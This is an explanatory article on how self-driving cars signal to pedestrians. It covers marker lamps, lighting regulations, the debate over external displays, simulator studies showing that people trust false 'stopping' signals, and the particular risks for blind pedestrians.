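Mercedes-Benz has won approval in California and Nevada for turquoise marker lamps that show when a car is driving itself. They are designed for cars with a person in the driver's seat who must be ready to take over, so the cars are not driverless in the sense used here. A police officer who sees that person watching a film can tell from the lamps why nobody is steering. The lamps don't indicate whether the car has noticed a pedestrian or is going to stop, so it matters little if a colour-blind pedestrian misreads one.

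A marker lamp could also lead some pedestrians to step in front of the car on purpose, if they learn that self-driving cars always brake for them. General Motors has patented a response to deliberate obstruction that starts with lights and sounds and can end with the car notifying the authorities, according to Tran and colleagues. Zoox has a recorded message for such cases: "Keep away from the vehicle. You're being recorded."

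### What do the rules allow?

Existing rules say much more about the colour and position of lamps than about what a driverless car must communicate:

| Rule | Effect on signals | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US lighting standard (FMVSS 108) | Restricts the colour, position, brightness and flashing of exterior lamps | In force, with changes proposed for driverless cars |
| UN Regulation 149 | Allows only white symbols in projections on the road | In force |
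| UN rules on marker lamps | Would require a steady light | Proposed in September 2026 |
| Chinese national standard on marker lamps | Would specify the lamps | A draft from 2023, not yet final when Tran and colleagues reviewed it |
| Singapore's rules on autonomous vehicles | Require distinctive lighting in automated mode | In force |

The American standard permits extra lamps as long as they don't make the required ones less effective, which appears to allow a roof display. A red or green strip beside the headlights would be much harder to fit within that rule.

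Zoox needed an exemption because its car doesn't meet the standards written for cars with drivers. NHTSA (2026) exempted it from certain requirements in eight federal standards, including the one on lighting, from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, which also announced that the agency intends to update the lighting standard for everyone.

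That update has begun. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Revives Rules for Car Bulb Size Reporting* lists a proposal to adapt the standard to cars with automated driving systems, mainly those without manual controls, with comments due by 25 November 2026. Its summary covers simpler designs and lower costs but doesn't mention a duty to signal to pedestrians. The United States still has no federal performance standards for driverless cars, and NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million project to help develop the first ones. Companies will therefore probably keep choosing their own signals for some time.

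The United Nations rule on projections would prohibit a green crosswalk projected on the road in countries that apply it. This doesn't harm colour-blind pedestrians, who can see a white symbol as well as anyone. But a white projection is as hard to see in sunlight as any other, and near a painted zebra crossing, people might not realise that it came from a car.

Another UN regulation, number 157, covers cars that keep themselves in a lane, but only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned, so it was never meant to settle how a car should behave towards someone at a kerb. China's draft has the prefix GB/T, which marks recommended standards, so carmakers could ignore it unless another law made it compulsory.

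None of these rules requires a signal that a disabled pedestrian can perceive. Tran and colleagues list 19 rules, standards and working groups relevant to external interfaces, and describe no such requirement. The closest is the warning sound for quiet electric cars, which applies with or without a driver, but in Europe it can stop when the car does. A car could therefore meet every lighting rule and still give a blind pedestrian no sign that it has stopped for them.

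### The case against added signals

Some researchers think driverless cars don't need special signals for pedestrians. Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou set out the arguments on both sides in a review that Tran and colleagues summarise. Sceptics argue that pedestrians already judge vehicles mostly by their motion, so a car without a driver needs no extra signals. They also think that every proposed signal poses a dilemma with no good answer, and that more lights would distract people from the traffic.

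Field studies with hidden drivers, such as the "ghost driver" study, are the best evidence for this view, because pedestrians on real streets risk being hit. Tran and colleagues conclude from such trials that the cues people take from a car's movement largely carry over to driverless cars.

But the studies mostly show that people can manage, not that they find it easy. The cars had human drivers, who could slow down in a familiar way and react to a hesitant pedestrian. Powell admitted that an early Waymo in San Francisco, by contrast, was over-cautious and often waited too long, and a car that keeps hesitating is harder to interpret than one that brakes decisively. A count of successful crossings could also easily miss people who couldn't see the car or who turned back when they noticed the empty seat.

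Sceptics can also point to the safety record. By Waymo's own calculation, its cars have had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had. The comparison can't separate the effect of the roof display from that of careful driving, but a display used mainly at stop signs is unlikely to explain much of such a large reduction. Most of it probably comes from continuous sensing and early braking, which protect pedestrians even when they notice no signal.

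### The case for them

Supporters reply that movement is sometimes ambiguous, and that a signal can correct a pedestrian's misreading of it. Google made this argument in a 2013 patent, and Waymo accepted it after operating in a crowded city, where Powell estimated that its cars met about 30 times as many pedestrians and cyclists as in Phoenix. Waymo had good reason to avoid extra equipment, but it concluded that movement cues were not enough when a car was standing still. This is stronger evidence than another favourable rating from students wearing headsets, though it supports using a signal only for stationary cars.

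The U.S. Department of Transportation (2022) recommends making the movements of driverless cars more consistent and easier to read, and replacing the driver's cues with external signals. Its research included six interfaces shown on a Cadillac, among them a light bar, a pair of eyes and the word "Yielding". The second recommendation rests partly on the idea that people now rely heavily on cues from drivers. In the experiment by AlAdawy and colleagues, however, people could seldom see the driver at all, which casts doubt on that idea. The first recommendation is easier to defend because it helps every sighted pedestrian and requires no extra attention.

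Neither side's argument about movement applies to blind pedestrians, who can't see the car move. It doesn't help them that most people cross safely without a signal.

The sounds that tell blind people when to cross at traffic lights caused a similar dispute. According to Tran and colleagues, many people thought these sounds unnecessary when they first appeared in the mid-twentieth century, and major American organisations of blind people disagreed with one another about them. Opponents worried that badly designed signals would create new risks and make people rely on them too much. The debate later shifted to which junctions needed the sounds and who would benefit. Tran and colleagues suggest asking the same questions about signals on driverless cars. This approach strongly supports a sound from a silent car that has stopped for a blind person, but gives little support to a light on a car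 that is visibly braking.

### Which mistakes are dangerous?

A missed signal can be trivial or fatal, depending on what it meant and what the car does next:

| Mistake | Sighted pedestrian | Blind pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't notice the marker lamp | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| Misses "I'm stopping" | Waits a little longer | May not cross at all |
| Misses "I'm about to move" | Can see the car start to roll | May be in front of it |
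| Believes a false "I'm stopping" or "cross" | May step out, but can check the car's movement | May step out with no way to check |

The second mistake is probably the most common and does sighted people very little harm. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, deaf and hearing participants stepped out about one second later when the car had no visual signal than when it displayed words. However, someone who feels unsure at every crossing may also start to avoid busy streets.

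A pedestrian's hesitation matters more if the car responds to it. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that the columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars in one week that didn't stop when he was trying to cross. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. One man's recordings can't show how often this happens. But if a pedestrian stands still because she missed the "I'm stopping" signal, the software could also wrongly predict that she won't cross, and the car might set off just as she steps out.

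If a pedestrian misses the signal "I'm about to move", the car should still brake again for her, which keeps most missed warnings from ending in injury. She gets hurt only if the car also fails to detect that she is in the way. But both failures can have the same cause, because if the sensors miss her, a warning that depends on detecting her won't be given either. A sound that the car makes every time it sets off doesn't depend on the sensors detecting her.

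### When people trust a wrong signal

False reassurance is the worst of the four mistakes because it can put someone in the road who would otherwise have stayed on the kerb. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, one of the studies behind the worry about over-reliance, Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested how readily this happens. Sixty people each faced 50 crossings in a simulator that projects the street on the walls around them. A display on the car normally lit up when the car was giving way, but in two of the trials it lit up and the car kept going.

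The first time the display came on without the car slowing down, 35% of participants walked into the road, even though they could see the car the whole time. For half the participants, the display normally came on a second before the car began to brake, and for the other half, a second after. The early display led people to cross sooner, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how many acted on the false signal. Showing the signal only after braking had begun therefore didn't teach people to check whether the car was slowing down.

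It is easier to be careless in a simulator, and people who have just seen a display work correctly many times in a row have good reason to trust it. Pedestrians who encountered a correct signal several times a day for a year would have even more reason to trust it.

One bad experience doesn't make pedestrians lastingly cautious either. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, an earlier virtual-reality study with 18 people, Holländer and colleagues showed one group displays that were sometimes wrong. Participants trusted the cars highly from the start. Their trust fell sharply after an error but recovered very quickly. With so few people, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the pattern matches the simulator results.

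Even a very reliable signal would sometimes mislead people if a large fleet used it. Waymo's cars had completed more than 20 million driverless trips by May 2026. Suppose that on each trip the car had signalled to five pedestrians, that each signal saved one second, and that one signal in a million was false. The 100 million signals would have saved about three years of waiting, spread over a vast number of people, but 100 of the signals would have been false. If people responded as they did in the simulator, 35 pedestrians would have stepped out in front of a car that wasn't stopping for them. Hard braking would save many of them, but most sighted people would surely still give up their share of the three years to avoid the risk.

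A signal helps a blind pedestrian more than a sighted one, but a false signal is also more dangerous to them. It may save them several minutes or let them use a crossing they would otherwise avoid. The safest design for them would link the sound to the wheels instead of the software's plan. The car would say "stopped" only once its wheels had stopped turning. The pedestrian would hear this several seconds later than an announcement of "stopping", but would not hear it if the car abandoned the stop.
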